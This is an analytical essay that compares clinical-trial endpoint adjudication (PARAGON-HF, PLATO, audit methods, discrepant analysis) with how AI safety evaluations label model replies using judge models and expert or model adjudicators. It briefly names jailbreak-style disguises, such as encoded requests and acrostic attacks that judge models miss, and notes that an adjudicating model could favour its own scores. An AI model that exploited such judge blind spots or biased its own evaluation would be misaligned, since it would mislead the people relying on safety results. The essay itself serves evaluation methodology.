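In the central analysis, an estimated 75% of patients were free of progression after week 12 and 80% of those were still free of it at week 18, so the estimate for week 18 is 60%. But if scans would have shown clear progression by week 18 in 12 of the 15 censored patients, the true figure would be 51%. The local readings give 48%, so the unblinded doctors would be closer to the true figure than the blinded reviewers.

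Censoring distorts the comparison between treatments when it affects one group more than the other. Doctors in an open-label trial may declare progression quickly in the control group so that those patients can switch treatment. Central reviewers would then reject more of the control group's progressions, which would make that group's results look too good and shrink the new treatment's measured advantage. The central hazard ratio would be closer to 1 than the local one, which is the pattern in Roche's open-label trials. Some of the apparent favouritism of local doctors could therefore be an error in the central analysis. The error can also go the other way, and Sjoquist and colleagues warn that full central review may exaggerate a treatment's effect.

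Some progressions don't appear on a scan. In ICON6, an ovarian cancer trial, doctors could declare progression based on a patient's "general deterioration" alone, according to *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*. A radiologist who sees only the images cannot confirm such a case.

One remedy is for central reviewers to read each scan before the local doctor acts on it, so that scanning continues if they disagree. Lian and colleagues see practical, ethical and legal obstacles to this, since a patient who seems to be getting worse may need a new treatment at once. Safety evaluations can avoid the problem more easily. Some of them test a model over many turns with a simulated user. If the conversation ends as soon as a judge model flags a reply, and an expert later overturns the flag, nobody will know whether the model would have failed later. Letting every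 conversation run to its planned end adds little expense and harms no one.

### Auditing a sample instead of reviewing everything

If central review usually confirms the local result, researchers could review scans from a random sample of patients, and review the rest only if they find a problem. An FDA notice, *Advisory Committees*, shows that the agency put this idea to its outside cancer experts in July 2012. According to Dodd, all of them agreed that trials should consider an audit, but they advised against abandoning central review. They thought that an audit would discourage bias, and that local doctors should still face the "threat" of a full review. Citeline's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that they also wanted the FDA to be able to require full review for some tumour types and trial sizes. They did not recommend a particular auditing method because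 they thought the methods were not ready yet.

Dodd describes two methods, both published in 2011. In the first, by Dodd and colleagues, central reviewers read a sample of patients' scans, and researchers check whether the treatment effect in that sample is statistically significant and large enough to matter to patients. In the second, by Amit and colleagues, researchers calculate how often local doctors and central reviewers disagree in each treatment group. A large difference between the groups suggests that local doctors judged them by different standards.

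The first method tests the result people care about, but it needs a large sample unless the treatment works very well. The second tests directly for differential error, but it can miss bias. Dodd mentions an FDA comparison of the two methods in 26 trials. In one of them, a trial of treatment for carcinoid tumours, the disagreement rates consistently failed to reveal bias.

Researchers should set the rule for moving to a full review before the audit starts. *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology*, by Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, describes the usual design. Researchers set a threshold for bias in advance, review all patients if the sample exceeds it, and otherwise stop. Without such a threshold, a sponsor could see unfavourable audit results and then decide that they didn't justify a full review. Tang and colleagues recommend a similar approach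 for higher-risk blood cancer trials, with full review if the audit finds a high rate of disagreement.

INTEGRATE shows how an audit can work, but also that a small one can establish little. Three senior researchers checked the local doctors' dates of progression for all 147 eligible patients, mostly from written scan reports, and disagreed with eight. The hazard ratio was 0.39 with the local dates and 0.40 after the check. Independent radiologists also read the actual scans of 20 patients, the first at each of the 18 hospitals plus two added later. They eventually agreed with the local doctor on 18 of them. In six of those 18 cases, the first radiologist had disagreed with the local doctor, and in four of the six a second radiologist sided with the local doctor. An audit that used one radiologist and treated every disagreement as a local error would have made the local doctors look much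 worse.

Twenty patients are also too few to rule out a bias large enough to matter. Sjoquist and colleagues simulated trials of 150 patients with a true hazard ratio of 0.60. When they dated progression four weeks too late with the drug and four weeks too early with the placebo in 10% of patients, the average hazard ratio fell to 0.54. If one date in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 patients has a 12% chance of containing no errors, and two or three errors are too few to show whether the errors favour the drug. Lian and colleagues list the need for a large sample, the delay and the choice between methods among the reasons audits remain uncommon in cancer trials.

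Auditing should be easier in a safety evaluation, because the conversations are already on file and an expert can read one faster than a radiologist can work through a patient's scans. The second method adapts well. Experts would read a random sample of replies from each model without knowing which model wrote each one or how the first-pass raters labelled it. The evaluators would then compare the models on how often the experts changed "safe" to "unsafe" and, separately, on how often they changed "unsafe" to "safe", because two models can have the same total number of changes in opposite directions.

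The sample still has to be large. Suppose experts read 200 replies from each of two models and change "safe" to "unsafe" for 12 of the new model's replies and four of the old one's. The raters seem to have been four percentage points more lenient with the new model, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7.8. A low threshold for full review also causes false alarms. If the experts would change 4% of labels for both models in the long run, samples of this size would still differ by more than two points about a quarter of the time. Evaluators who want to detect a bias of two points need several times as many replies, or must accept that some full reviews will find nothing wrong.

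## Trials in which the committee itself moved the result

Endpoint committees rarely change a trial's conclusion, but in two large heart trials, whether the drug officially worked depended on whose labels were used. In PARAGON-HF, the drug narrowly failed on the committee's labels, although the site investigators' reports suggested a benefit. In PLATO, the drug succeeded on the committee's labels, but critics say it would have failed on the investigators' labels.

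### PARAGON-HF's narrow miss

PARAGON-HF compared sacubitril/valsartan, a two-drug pill that Novartis sells as Entresto, with valsartan alone. The analysis included 4,796 patients with heart failure whose hearts still pumped out a normal or nearly normal share of their blood with each beat. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking which pill. The main outcome combined cardiovascular deaths with all hospitalisations for heart failure, including repeat admissions of the same patient.

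To succeed, the trial needed a two-sided P value below 0.048, slightly stricter than the usual 0.05 because the plan included an earlier look at the data. A briefing document from the FDA (2020) compares the results under several sets of labels:

| Events counted | Sacubitril/valsartan | Valsartan | Rate ratio (95% interval) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's labels (main result) | 894 | 1,009 | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) | 0.059 |
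| Committee's labels, plus urgent visits | 934 | 1,064 | 0.86 (0.75 to 0.99) | 0.040 |
| Investigators' labels | 1,064 | 1,241 | 0.84 (0.74 to 0.97) | 0.014 |
| Investigators' labels, plus urgent visits | 1,200 | 1,414 | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.95) | 0.006 |

An urgent visit means treatment for worsening heart failure without an overnight hospital stay. The trial's plan listed the second analysis as exploratory, and the last two were done only after the main result was known. Their P values are nominal because they are not adjusted for the number of analyses that people could have tried once they knew the trial had missed its primary endpoint.

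The P values fell only partly because there were more events, though the FDA gives that as the only reason. If the rate ratio had stayed at 0.87, the investigators' narrower confidence interval would have given a P value of about 0.04. The rest of the fall to 0.014 came from the small change in the rate ratio, to 0.84.

The decision to count repeat hospitalisations also affected the result. Counting only each patient's first event gives a hazard ratio of 0.92 (0.81 to 1.03) with the committee's labels and 0.91 (0.81 to 1.02) with the investigators', so the result would not have been statistically significant with either set of labels.

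### Experts who answered in probabilities

The committee had rejected 566 hospitalisations that investigators had attributed to heart failure. After the trial, the FDA asked for a second reading of these events, leaving out four that the committee had reclassified as urgent visits. It worked like this:

1. Three independent heart failure experts, who did not know the treatment, rated the chance that each event was a real heart failure hospitalisation as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.
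2. Statisticians averaged the three ratings. An event rated 50%, 75% and 100% got a probability of 75%.
3. They made 1,000 copies of the trial's data and added each event to a copy with that probability, so this event would appear in about 750 of them.
4. They ran the main analysis on every copy and combined the results with Rubin's rule, which averages the estimates and widens the interval to reflect how much they vary between copies.

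All three experts were certain that 17 of the 562 events were real and that 95 were not. For the other 450, at least one expert was unsure or the experts disagreed. On average, they gave a rejected event a 40% chance of being real, which added the equivalent of 104 events to the sacubitril/valsartan group and 124 to the valsartan group. The rate ratio stayed at 0.87, but the confidence interval narrowed to 0.75 to 0.997 and the P value fell to 0.045, just below the trial's significance threshold.

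This method usefully distinguishes a file that almost meets the definition from one that offers no support for it, whereas a yes-or-no ruling rejects both. The FDA describes this as giving "partial credit", and an AI evaluation could record contested labels the same way. But the experts reread only the rejected hospitalisations, and every confirmed one kept a probability of 100%, so the second reading could add events but not remove any. No one could check whether events rated at 75% were real three times out of four.

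### The price of strict evidence rules

In PARAGON-HF, a hospitalisation counted only if the patient stayed overnight and received a listed treatment. The patient also had to have at least one symptom of heart failure, such as worsening breathlessness, and at least two signs, such as fluid in the lungs or swollen legs. According to the FDA, the committee's charter was designed for high specificity, even if that meant low sensitivity. The committee therefore had to reject even a real episode of heart failure if the hospital's records showed only one sign.

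If the three experts' probabilities were about right, they give a rough idea of how different rules would have treated the 562 rejected events:

| Rule | Events added | Real events missed | False events added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add none, as the committee did | 0 | 228 | 0 |
| Add those with a probability of at least 50% | 248 | 52 | 72 |
| Add all, as the investigators did | 562 | 0 | 334 |

The committee's rule missed the most real events but added no false ones. That is reasonable for comparing two treatments if both groups lose about the same share of events, though losing events makes the estimate less precise.

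False events normally pull the rate ratio towards 1, but in PARAGON-HF it moved away from 1. The experts considered 248 events at least 50% likely to be heart failure, and 15% fewer of these occurred with sacubitril/valsartan than with valsartan (114 against 134). Of the 314 events they considered less likely, 27% fewer occurred with sacubitril/valsartan (133 against 181). So the investigators' better result came mainly from the events that looked least like heart failure. The difference could be chance, or the drug might also prevent some other illnesses that resemble heart failure. Either way, the pattern is a reason not to treat the investigators' result as just a more precise version of the committee's.

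People who test AI agents face the same choice when a log is incomplete. Suppose an agent starts to delete a customer's files and the log stops before showing whether it finished. A rule that requires proof will miss some real failures, and a rule that accepts the attempt as proof will count some deletions that never happened. If one model's logs break off more often than another's, the strict rule will favour that model.

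### What the advisers and the agency decided

The FDA had encouraged Novartis to apply for a wider approval despite the missed target, and had suggested some of the later analyses. In its briefing document, the FDA calls the value of adjudication "questionable" in a blinded trial whose investigators have the right expertise, but it also warns that unplanned analyses are less rigorous than those planned in advance.

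In December 2020, the agency asked its outside heart and kidney advisers whether PARAGON-HF, "perhaps supported by previous studies", was enough to justify any approved use. MDedge's *FDA panel supports expanded HF role for sacubitril/valsartan* reports that they voted 12 to 1 that it was. The only vote against came from the panel's chair, Julia Lewis, who was concerned that the drug can cause low blood pressure. She said in summary that her colleagues saw the usual P value threshold of 0.05 as "not written in stone". Norman Stockbridge, who ran the FDA division responsible, told the panel that no law required that threshold.

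The vote does not show that the advisers preferred the investigators' labels, because the question let them rely on other evidence, including an earlier trial in which the drug clearly helped patients with weaker hearts. A commentary in The Hospitalist called the question vaguely worded. Panel member Cynthia Chauhan asked whether the decision would open a "floodgate" for companies to revive failed trials. Steven Nissen, another member, replied that such reanalysis should be rare and careful, according to MDedge.

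Her worry is serious. A company has little reason to bring up the investigators' labels unless its drug fails on the committee's. If success on either set is enough, more ineffective drugs will pass than the P value implies.

The FDA widened the approval in February 2021. Its *Approval Package* (2021) removes the restriction to patients with weak hearts but adds that the benefits are clearest in patients whose hearts pump less than normal. Novartis (2021) estimated that about five million of the more than six million Americans with chronic heart failure might now be suitable for the drug.

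The FDA never replaced the committee's result with a more favourable one. A later version of the FDA label still gives a rate ratio of 0.87 with a confidence interval that includes 1, and calls the result a "numerical reduction". The American College of Cardiology's *Prospective Comparison of ARNI With ARB Global Outcomes in HF* (2019), a trial summary updated in December 2024, still says that PARAGON-HF failed to show a benefit.

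### The same drug after a heart attack

PARADISE-MI, also double-blind, compared sacubitril/valsartan with ramipril, an older heart drug, in 5,661 patients who had just had a heart attack. Its main outcome was the first cardiovascular death, hospitalisation for heart failure or episode of heart failure treated outside hospital. The hazard ratio was 0.90 (0.78 to 1.04) for events that the committee confirmed and 0.85 (0.75 to 0.96) for all events that investigators reported. The researchers had planned the analysis of investigator-reported events before they saw the results, unlike the equivalent analysis in PARAGON-HF.

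*Sacubitril/valsartan versus ramipril for patients with acute myocardial infarction* (Berwanger, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the trial using the win ratio. The analysis paired every patient on one drug with every patient on the other, about eight million pairs, to see which patient had done better. It compared each pair first on confirmed cardiovascular deaths and, if they tied, on unconfirmed cardiovascular deaths, then confirmed hospitalisations, then unconfirmed ones, and so on. Sacubitril/valsartan won 1,265,767 pairs and lost 1,079,502, and the rest were ties, giving a win ratio of 1.17 (1.03 to 1.33). With only confirmed events, the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.30), which was not statistically significant.

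This method gives an unconfirmed event partial weight instead of rejecting it or counting it in full. Berwanger and colleagues argue that many unconfirmed events were probably real, because the committee rejected some for missing documents and others for lack of a qualifying treatment. They accept that a later analysis cannot turn a neutral trial into a positive one. One of them worked for Novartis, and they devised the analysis after the main result was known. The analysis shows how much the result depended on the unconfirmed events, but not how many were real.

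### PLATO and the heart attacks nobody reported

PLATO compared two anti-clotting drugs, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients who had just had a heart attack or unstable angina. By the committee's labels, 9.8% of the ticagrelor group and 11.7% of the clopidogrel group had a heart attack or stroke or died of a vascular cause within a year. The hazard ratio was 0.84 (0.77 to 0.92). For site-reported events alone, the hazard ratio was 0.92 and not statistically significant (P = 0.095), according to FDA reviews cited by Serebruany and colleagues.

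Heart attacks account for much of the change. The trial's own investigators have published both counts:

| Heart attacks | Ticagrelor | Clopidogrel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by sites | 580 | 618 | 38 |
| Counted by the committee | 610 | 689 | 79 |

The committee's total was higher partly because it also looked for events that sites had not reported. Damaged heart muscle releases proteins that a blood test can detect even if the patient has no symptoms. A trial office can screen these results and open a case whenever a value passes a set limit. In PLATO, the committee also reviewed every patient who had heart surgery. When it found a possible event that the site had not reported, the sponsor or its contractor asked the site to register it, and the local doctor had to agree before the committee could rule on it.

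The committee counted 30 more heart attacks than the sites did in the ticagrelor group and 71 more in the clopidogrel group. A fair search could produce that difference if ticagrelor prevents small heart attacks that doctors tend to miss, but so could an unfair search, for example if staff followed up abnormal blood tests more thoroughly in the clopidogrel group. We can't tell from the totals alone which explanation is right.

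In 2012, the critics Serebruany and Atar compared PLATO with TRITON, a trial of the anti-clotting drug prasugrel, and RECORD, a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. In all three, the committee's count of heart attacks favoured the new drug more than the sites' count did. Three trials are too few to show that committees generally favour new drugs, and the 47 trials in Cochrane's review showed no such tendency on average.

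### The 2025 reanalysis

Serebruany and colleagues later sued under the US freedom of information law and obtained the FDA's list of 10,704 adjudicated events from PLATO. They report that the committee and the sites differed on 211 of the 1,878 events in the main outcome:

| Main-outcome event | Differences favouring ticagrelor | Differences favouring clopidogrel |
|---|---|---|
| Vascular death | 59 | 23 |
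| Heart attack | 73 | 45 |
| Stroke | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 139 | 72 |

They conclude that adjudication inflated ticagrelor's benefit and led to its approval. They have long criticized the trial. Victor Serebruany has published critiques of it for years, and Thomas Marciniak, another of the six, reviewed the drug for the FDA and recommended against approval.

Their statistics contain obvious errors. They give a ratio of 2.31 for heart attacks with a confidence interval of 2.79 to 43.94, and a ratio of 1.37 for strokes with an interval of 2.66 to 63.28, so neither interval contains the estimate. Another table lists 936 disagreements over vascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and they do not explain why only 211 affected the main outcome, although repeat events may account for some of the gap. They put the probability of such an uneven split at one in 485 trillion. If each difference were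 equally likely to favour either drug, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 139 to 72 would be about one in 200,000.

That is still very unlikely, and the basic count is plausible. The committee recorded 150 fewer main-outcome events with ticagrelor than with clopidogrel. Undoing a net shift of 67 events would reduce the gap to 83, which is roughly consistent with the sites' hazard ratio of 0.92. If ticagrelor works, a fair committee's decisions might slightly favour it, because clopidogrel patients would have more missed events to find. But with a true hazard ratio of 0.84, only about 54% of missed events would be in the clopidogrel group, whereas 66% of the differences favoured ticagrelor.

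An uneven split still does not prove that the committee knew who was taking which drug. Across all types of event, the disagreements split almost evenly, with 2,706 favouring ticagrelor and 2,535 favouring clopidogrel. A committee that wanted ticagrelor to win would also have had a motive to play down the bleeding it caused, since bleeding is the main danger of such drugs, but disagreements about bleeding split 763 to 696.

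Serebruany and colleagues admit that they have no proof of unblinding and that chance remains a possible explanation. They also suggest that the committee may have received thorough files for clopidogrel events and incomplete ones for ticagrelor events. They have no direct evidence for this either, but blinded reviewers can still reach biased decisions if the people who prepare their files know the treatment.

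The committee's independence was also in question. According to Serebruany and colleagues, the FDA found that the sponsor, AstraZeneca, had approved the committee's membership, and an FDA inspector found no records of how the members were chosen.

### The BMJ investigation and the trial leaders' defence

In December 2024, the medical journal *The BMJ* published its own investigation. BMJ Group's *Ticagrelor costs the US over $750m a year* summarises the findings, which include discrepancies in the number, causes and dates of deaths reported by PLATO's investigators. The trial's original paper had also left out some deaths. The journal that published that paper did not dispute the error but said it would probably not correct it if the authors could not be reached or could not access the data.

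Critics also point out that ticagrelor did worse at sites monitored by outside contractors than at sites AstraZeneca monitored itself. The trial's co-chairs, Robert Harrington and Lars Wallentin, say there is no reason to suspect the monitoring affected the results, and cite an analysis by two senior academic statisticians. *The BMJ* found that this analysis had not compared the main outcome between the two kinds of site, and that its lead author had not disclosed that he was once AstraZeneca's chief statistician.

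The comparison between sites is weak evidence of misconduct. The contractors monitored whole countries, including the United States, so differences in patients or medical care could also explain the gap. The co-chairs did not respond to *The BMJ*, and AstraZeneca referred the journal to a 2014 statement.

That statement followed a US Justice Department investigation that Serebruany had helped to guide. AstraZeneca announced in August 2014 that the department had closed its inquiry and planned no further action. The closure does not settle whether the committee classified the disputed events correctly, and Serebruany wants the department to investigate again.

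### Which version was right?

These cases show that a committee can decide a close result through the definition it applies, the documents it demands and the events it searches for. Its independence also matters, because people who doubt the committee will doubt the result. We can't tell from these cases which set of labels was closer to the truth. In PARAGON-HF, the FDA's experts thought that the committee had rejected many real events and the trial's investigators had reported many false ones, so both sets of labels were probably wrong in places.

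Evidence that does not depend on the disputed labels, such as deaths from any cause, can help show whether a drug worked. In PLATO, 4.5% of ticagrelor patients died of any cause, against 5.9% of clopidogrel patients, and Serebruany and colleagues concede that adjudication does not explain this difference. The difference supports a real benefit, although *The BMJ*'s questions about how deaths were recorded weaken that support. In PARAGON-HF, deaths from any cause were almost equal, at 342 and 349, which is little help in judging whether the drug prevented hospitalisations.

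A developer comparing two AI models often has no such outcome to use instead. If its new model passes a safety test on the first-pass labels and fails on the experts' labels, or the reverse, the developer will be tempted to argue for whichever result it prefers. It can guard against this by deciding before the test which labels will count and how much evidence a failure requires, and by letting someone outside the company choose the experts and prepare the files they review.

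## How the choice of cases to adjudicate biases the labels

An expert can correct only the labels they see. To save time, most trials and safety evaluations send the expert either the cases that a first-pass rater flagged or the cases on which raters disagreed. Each choice leaves a predictable kind of error in the ground truth.

### Reviewing only what someone flagged

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, describe a two-stage approach in which a site assessor labels every patient, central assessors review only the suspected events, and an event counts only if both accept it. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it can't find events that the first stage missed, and it adds new misses when central assessors reject real events. Assuming non-differential error, Kahan and colleagues found that this approach typically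 biases the treatment effect more than central review of every patient. They advise against it unless the threshold for passing a case to central review is extremely low.

Suppose first-pass raters miss 10% of unsafe replies and flag 10% of safe ones, while an expert makes each mistake 5% of the time, independently of the raters. If the expert reviews only flagged replies, a reply is labeled unsafe only when both the raters and the expert judge it unsafe. This happens for 85.5% of unsafe replies (0.90 × 0.95) and 0.5% of safe ones (0.10 × 0.05). The table compares the options for two models whose replies are actually unsafe 10% and 5% of the time. In the low-threshold row, raters flag anything doubtful, so they catch 98% of unsafe replies but also flag 30% of safe ones.

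| Who labels | Failures missed | Safe replies counted as failures | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0% | 0% | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 2.0 |
| First-pass raters only | 10% | 10% | 18% | 14% | 4 points | 1.29 |
| Expert reviews flagged replies | 14.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 4.75% | 4.25 points | 1.89 |
| Expert reviews flagged replies, low threshold | 6.9% | 1.5% | 10.7% | 6.1% | 4.6 points | 1.75 |
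| Expert labels every reply | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 1.47 |

Kahan and colleagues measured bias in the difference between groups. Reviewing only flagged replies does slightly worse on that measure than reviewing everything. It does much better on the ratio between groups, because the second review removes nearly all the false alarms. The advice against this two-stage approach is therefore less compelling for trials that report ratios of rare events, as most heart trials do.

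The expert who reads only flagged replies leaves 14.5% of failures uncounted, nearly three times as many as the expert who reads everything. If the first-pass raters seldom raise false alarms, the review can even make the comparison worse. If they flagged only 2% of safe replies, the raters alone would report a difference of 4.4 points, and the expert's review would reduce it to 4.3.

Lowering the threshold helps with both problems. The expert in that row reads 368 of model A's 1,000 replies, and the result keeps more of the true difference than a full review does. Searching for unreported events can also find misses. GLASSY's committee did this, but few of the unblinded trials in Cochrane's review did.

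### Reviewing only the disagreements

When two raters disagree, either may be wrong, so sending the case to an expert can correct errors in both directions. When nobody knows whether site or central assessors are more accurate, Kahan and colleagues recommend having one of each label the case and a second central assessor break any tie. This works well for producing labels if the assessors' errors are mostly unrelated. It works much less well for scoring one of the raters whose disagreements determined which cases were adjudicated, as evaluators do when they use the final labels to score a judge model that was one of those raters.

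In diagnostic test evaluation, this problem arises in discrepant analysis, also called discrepancy analysis. Researchers compare a new test with an imperfect reference test and run a third, "resolver" test only where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard, reports that experts typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, on evidence for laboratory practice, also cites it as an example of how establishing the truth for only some specimens introduces bias.

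To see the bias in a safety evaluation, take 1,000 conversations that a judge model and a human have both labelled safe or unsafe. Each is wrong on 100 of them, and they share half of those errors:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 850 | 50 |
| Judge wrong | 50 | 50 |

With only two possible labels, a judge and a human who are both wrong must have given the same label. They therefore disagree on only 100 conversations. A perfect adjudicator reads those 100 and rules correctly on every one, siding with the judge 50 times. The judge now matches the final label in the 850 conversations where both were right, the 50 where the adjudicator took its side, and the 50 where both were wrong. Its measured accuracy is 95%, although it was right only 90% of the time. In general:

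measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of cases on which both are wrong

Before adjudication, the judge agreed with the human on 900 conversations, so its score was 90%, which happened to match its true accuracy. The adjudicator halved the number of wrong labels but made the judge's score less accurate, because the remaining wrong labels are the ones on which the judge made the same mistake as the human.

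The size of the problem depends on how many errors the two share. If each is wrong 10% of the time:

| Errors shared | Judge's score before adjudication | Judge's score after adjudication | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten, as expected if errors are unrelated | 82% | 91% | 90% |
| Half | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Adjudicating only the cases where the human and the judge disagree is clearly worthwhile if their errors are unrelated, because the judge is no longer marked wrong for the human's mistakes. If they share every error, they never disagree, so there is nothing to adjudicate. Adjudication brings the judge's score closer to its true value only when the human alone is wrong more than twice as often as both are wrong.

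The bias can also rank judges incorrectly. Suppose a second judge is also right 90% of the time, but its errors are unrelated to those of the first judge and the human. Scored on the same final labels, it would get about 86%, nine points below the first judge. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found a similar pattern in simulated medical tests, where an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not.

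Diagnostic researchers still use the method despite these warnings. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for respiratory viruses, retested only the discordant specimens with a third test, and used the majority result of the three as a new reference for both. But when the first two tests agreed, they already formed a majority, so a third test could not have changed the reference.

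In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, researchers investigated 62 discrepant results and could not resolve 34. After this investigation, the new test's agreement with positive reference results rose to 95.3%. It could not have fallen, because nobody retested the results on which the test and the reference agreed.

*Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled its discrepancies more safely by publishing the extra tests but leaving the original performance figures unchanged. The microbiologists' guidance also recommends reporting "positive and negative agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity where no sound reference exists. A company testing a judge model could follow both practices by publishing the model's agreement with the first-pass raters before any adjudication, and calling it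 agreement instead of accuracy.

### Sampling the cases on which everyone agreed

The remedy is to have the adjudicator also label a random sample of agreed cases, without knowing which they are. In the example, the judge and the human agreed on 900 conversations. A random sample of 180 would be expected to contain ten of their 50 shared errors. Each sampled case stands for five, so the calculation weights the two groups by their true sizes:

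estimated accuracy = (0.9 × 170/180) + (0.1 × 50/100) = 90%

The estimate has a margin of error of roughly three points, because it depends on finding a handful of errors. The weighting matters as much as the sample, because if the evaluators only corrected the ten wrong labels and recalculated the score, the judge would still get 94%. The conversations that nobody checked would still contain 40 shared errors. Cancer researchers have proposed similar random audits of scans, though mainly to decide whether a full review is needed.

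Yang and colleagues came close to this remedy in their Chinese safety benchmark by having experts check a fifth of the unanimous labels blind. But the experts corrected only the labels they checked, so they would have caught only about one in five of the errors that all three judge models shared. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their review can miss shared systematic errors, but they do not report how often the experts overturned a unanimous label, which readers would need to know to estimate how many such errors remain.

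Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, also use disagreement between models to decide which cases experts review. Their benchmark tests whether AI systems can apply platforms' rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury to posts that combine an image with text. They asked GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model to judge each post twice. Experts reviewed every post on which the four answers differed, plus a random 300 of the unanimous cases to look for errors the models shared.

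Of 1,161 split cases, the experts confirmed the provisional label in 651, changed it in 440 and removed 86. (These add up to 1,177, a small discrepancy that Lu and colleagues do not explain.) The experts changed nearly four labels in ten, so their review was useful, and this rate suggests that disagreement between models is a good guide to doubtful cases. It does not measure errors in the unanimous cases, and the published table of outcomes covers only the splits. Even if experts found no errors in a sample of 300 unanimous cases, the error rate across all such cases could still be about 1%.

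Lu and colleagues ran another check that does include unanimous cases. Two experts completed the benchmark's four tasks on a sample of 450 cases they had not adjudicated. They scored between 87 and 92 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed labels and false ones. This is good evidence that other trained people can reproduce most of the labels, although the sample came from the cases that had not been removed.

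### Dropping cases that nobody could settle

Removing unresolved cases changes what a score measures. Suppose a judge model labels 900 clear conversations with 95% accuracy and 100 contested ones with 55% accuracy. It gets 855 + 55 = 910 right, or 91%. If evaluators drop the contested conversations, its score rises to 95% even though the judge hasn't changed. The increase equals the share of cases dropped multiplied by the gap in accuracy between kept and dropped cases, here 10% × 40 points = 4 points.

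Removing the contested conversations can also change which judge scores higher. A second judge with 94% accuracy on the clear conversations and 80% on the contested ones would score 92.6% on the full set, compared with the first judge's 91%. After the removal, the second judge would score 94% and the first 95%. A developer who used these scores to choose a judge for difficult conversations would pick the first, which is less accurate on them.

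Contrary to the assumption behind these figures, some contested cases have no correct label that anyone could establish, and forcing a label on them would add noise. Lu and colleagues removed a post if, for example, the policy allowed incompatible readings, the image contradicted the text, or the answer depended on private information about the user's account. They removed 86 cases, about 4% of the total. Removing them would raise a system's accuracy by less than three percentage points even if it had got all 86 wrong and 70% of the rest right.

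When a post lacked information about its audience or purpose that could change the ruling, Lu and colleagues kept the post in the benchmark and made "underdetermined" the correct answer. These posts make up 1,248 of the 2,166 cases, and they reveal a weakness that a test set of clear cases would hide. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised over 90% of the posts that contained enough information for a ruling, but only 4% to 13% of those that did not, depending on the type of content. Similarly, if raters had seen only an excerpt of the helpline conversation, an evaluation could give credit to a judge model that asks for the earlier messages.

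When evaluators exclude cases from a rate, readers need to know where those cases came from. Yang and colleagues excluded 465 disputed replies, 1.2% of the total. The unsafe rate across all four models is 19.0% without them. It would be 18.8% if they were all safe and 20.0% if they were all unsafe, so the exclusion hardly affects the overall result.

Two of the 21 methods used to disguise risky requests produced 365 of the 465 disputed replies. One method encodes the request and asks the model to decode it, and the other asks for the answer in code. For the first method, the unsafe rate is 34% without the disputed replies, but could range from 30% to 44% depending on how they are counted. A model that often answers in unreadable code could therefore look safer on that attack because experts could not agree about its replies. Publishing the range alongside the rate would make this visible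 with almost no extra work.

### When the adjudicator is another language model

A language model can adjudicate thousands of cases cheaply, but it cannot correct errors in cases it never receives. Suppose two models, like the judge and the human above, are each wrong on 100 conversations, with 50 errors in common. A third model settles their 100 disagreements. If it is right about 80 of them, the final labels contain the 50 shared errors plus the 20 it got wrong, or 70 in total. If it is right about only 50, they contain 100 errors, as many as the labels from either of the first two models alone.

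Kahan and colleagues consider three assessors who each wrongly report an event in 10% of patients who didn't have one. At one extreme, the assessors' errors are unrelated, and a majority vote reduces the false-positive rate to 2.8%. At the other, they always make the same errors, and the rate stays at 10%.

Agreement among several models can be poor evidence that a reply is safe, because different models can miss the same unsafe replies. Yang and colleagues tested seven judge models on replies to an acrostic attack, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out a harmful phrase. None of the seven caught more than 14% of the unsafe replies. Any three of them would therefore have agreed that more than half of the unsafe replies were safe, and an adjudicator who received only disagreements would never have seen those replies. Yang and colleagues used four other models to build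 the ground truth, however, and the final labels mark most replies to this attack as unsafe.

*Before You Continue* (2026) compares models with a person more directly. It tests whether chatbots notice that a user is about to break a time limit, for instance by drinking water too soon before sedation. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the replies. Claude Opus 5 then ruled on 555 replies that the two models disagreed about or that an automatic check had flagged, and changed 182 labels. The first two models agreed closely (kappa 0.86). A human annotator who had not seen the labels agreed with them much less (kappa 0.53 on a sample from the main test set).

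This gap suggests that both models read replies in a way that the annotator does not. It doesn't prove that the models share errors, because the only annotator may also have made mistakes. The researchers also told both models the rule, the time that had passed and whether the user's request broke the rule, which could make them agree. The annotator reviewed only two of the labels that Opus 5 had changed and agreed with both changes, but two labels are too few to show how well Opus 5 adjudicated. *Before You Continue* says that further human checks must include replies on which the two models agree.

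Opus 5 was also one of the 13 chatbots being tested. It caught 84.9% of violations, while the runner-up, Kimi K3, caught 47.8%. Favouritism in its corrections could not fully explain that 37-point lead, because even if all 173 labels it changed in the main test set had turned its own failures into successes, they would account for only about 20 points. But Kimi K3 was less than a point ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a few biased rulings could have determined which of the two ranked higher. Yang and colleagues avoided this conflict of interest by keeping the models that built the labels separate from the judges they tested.

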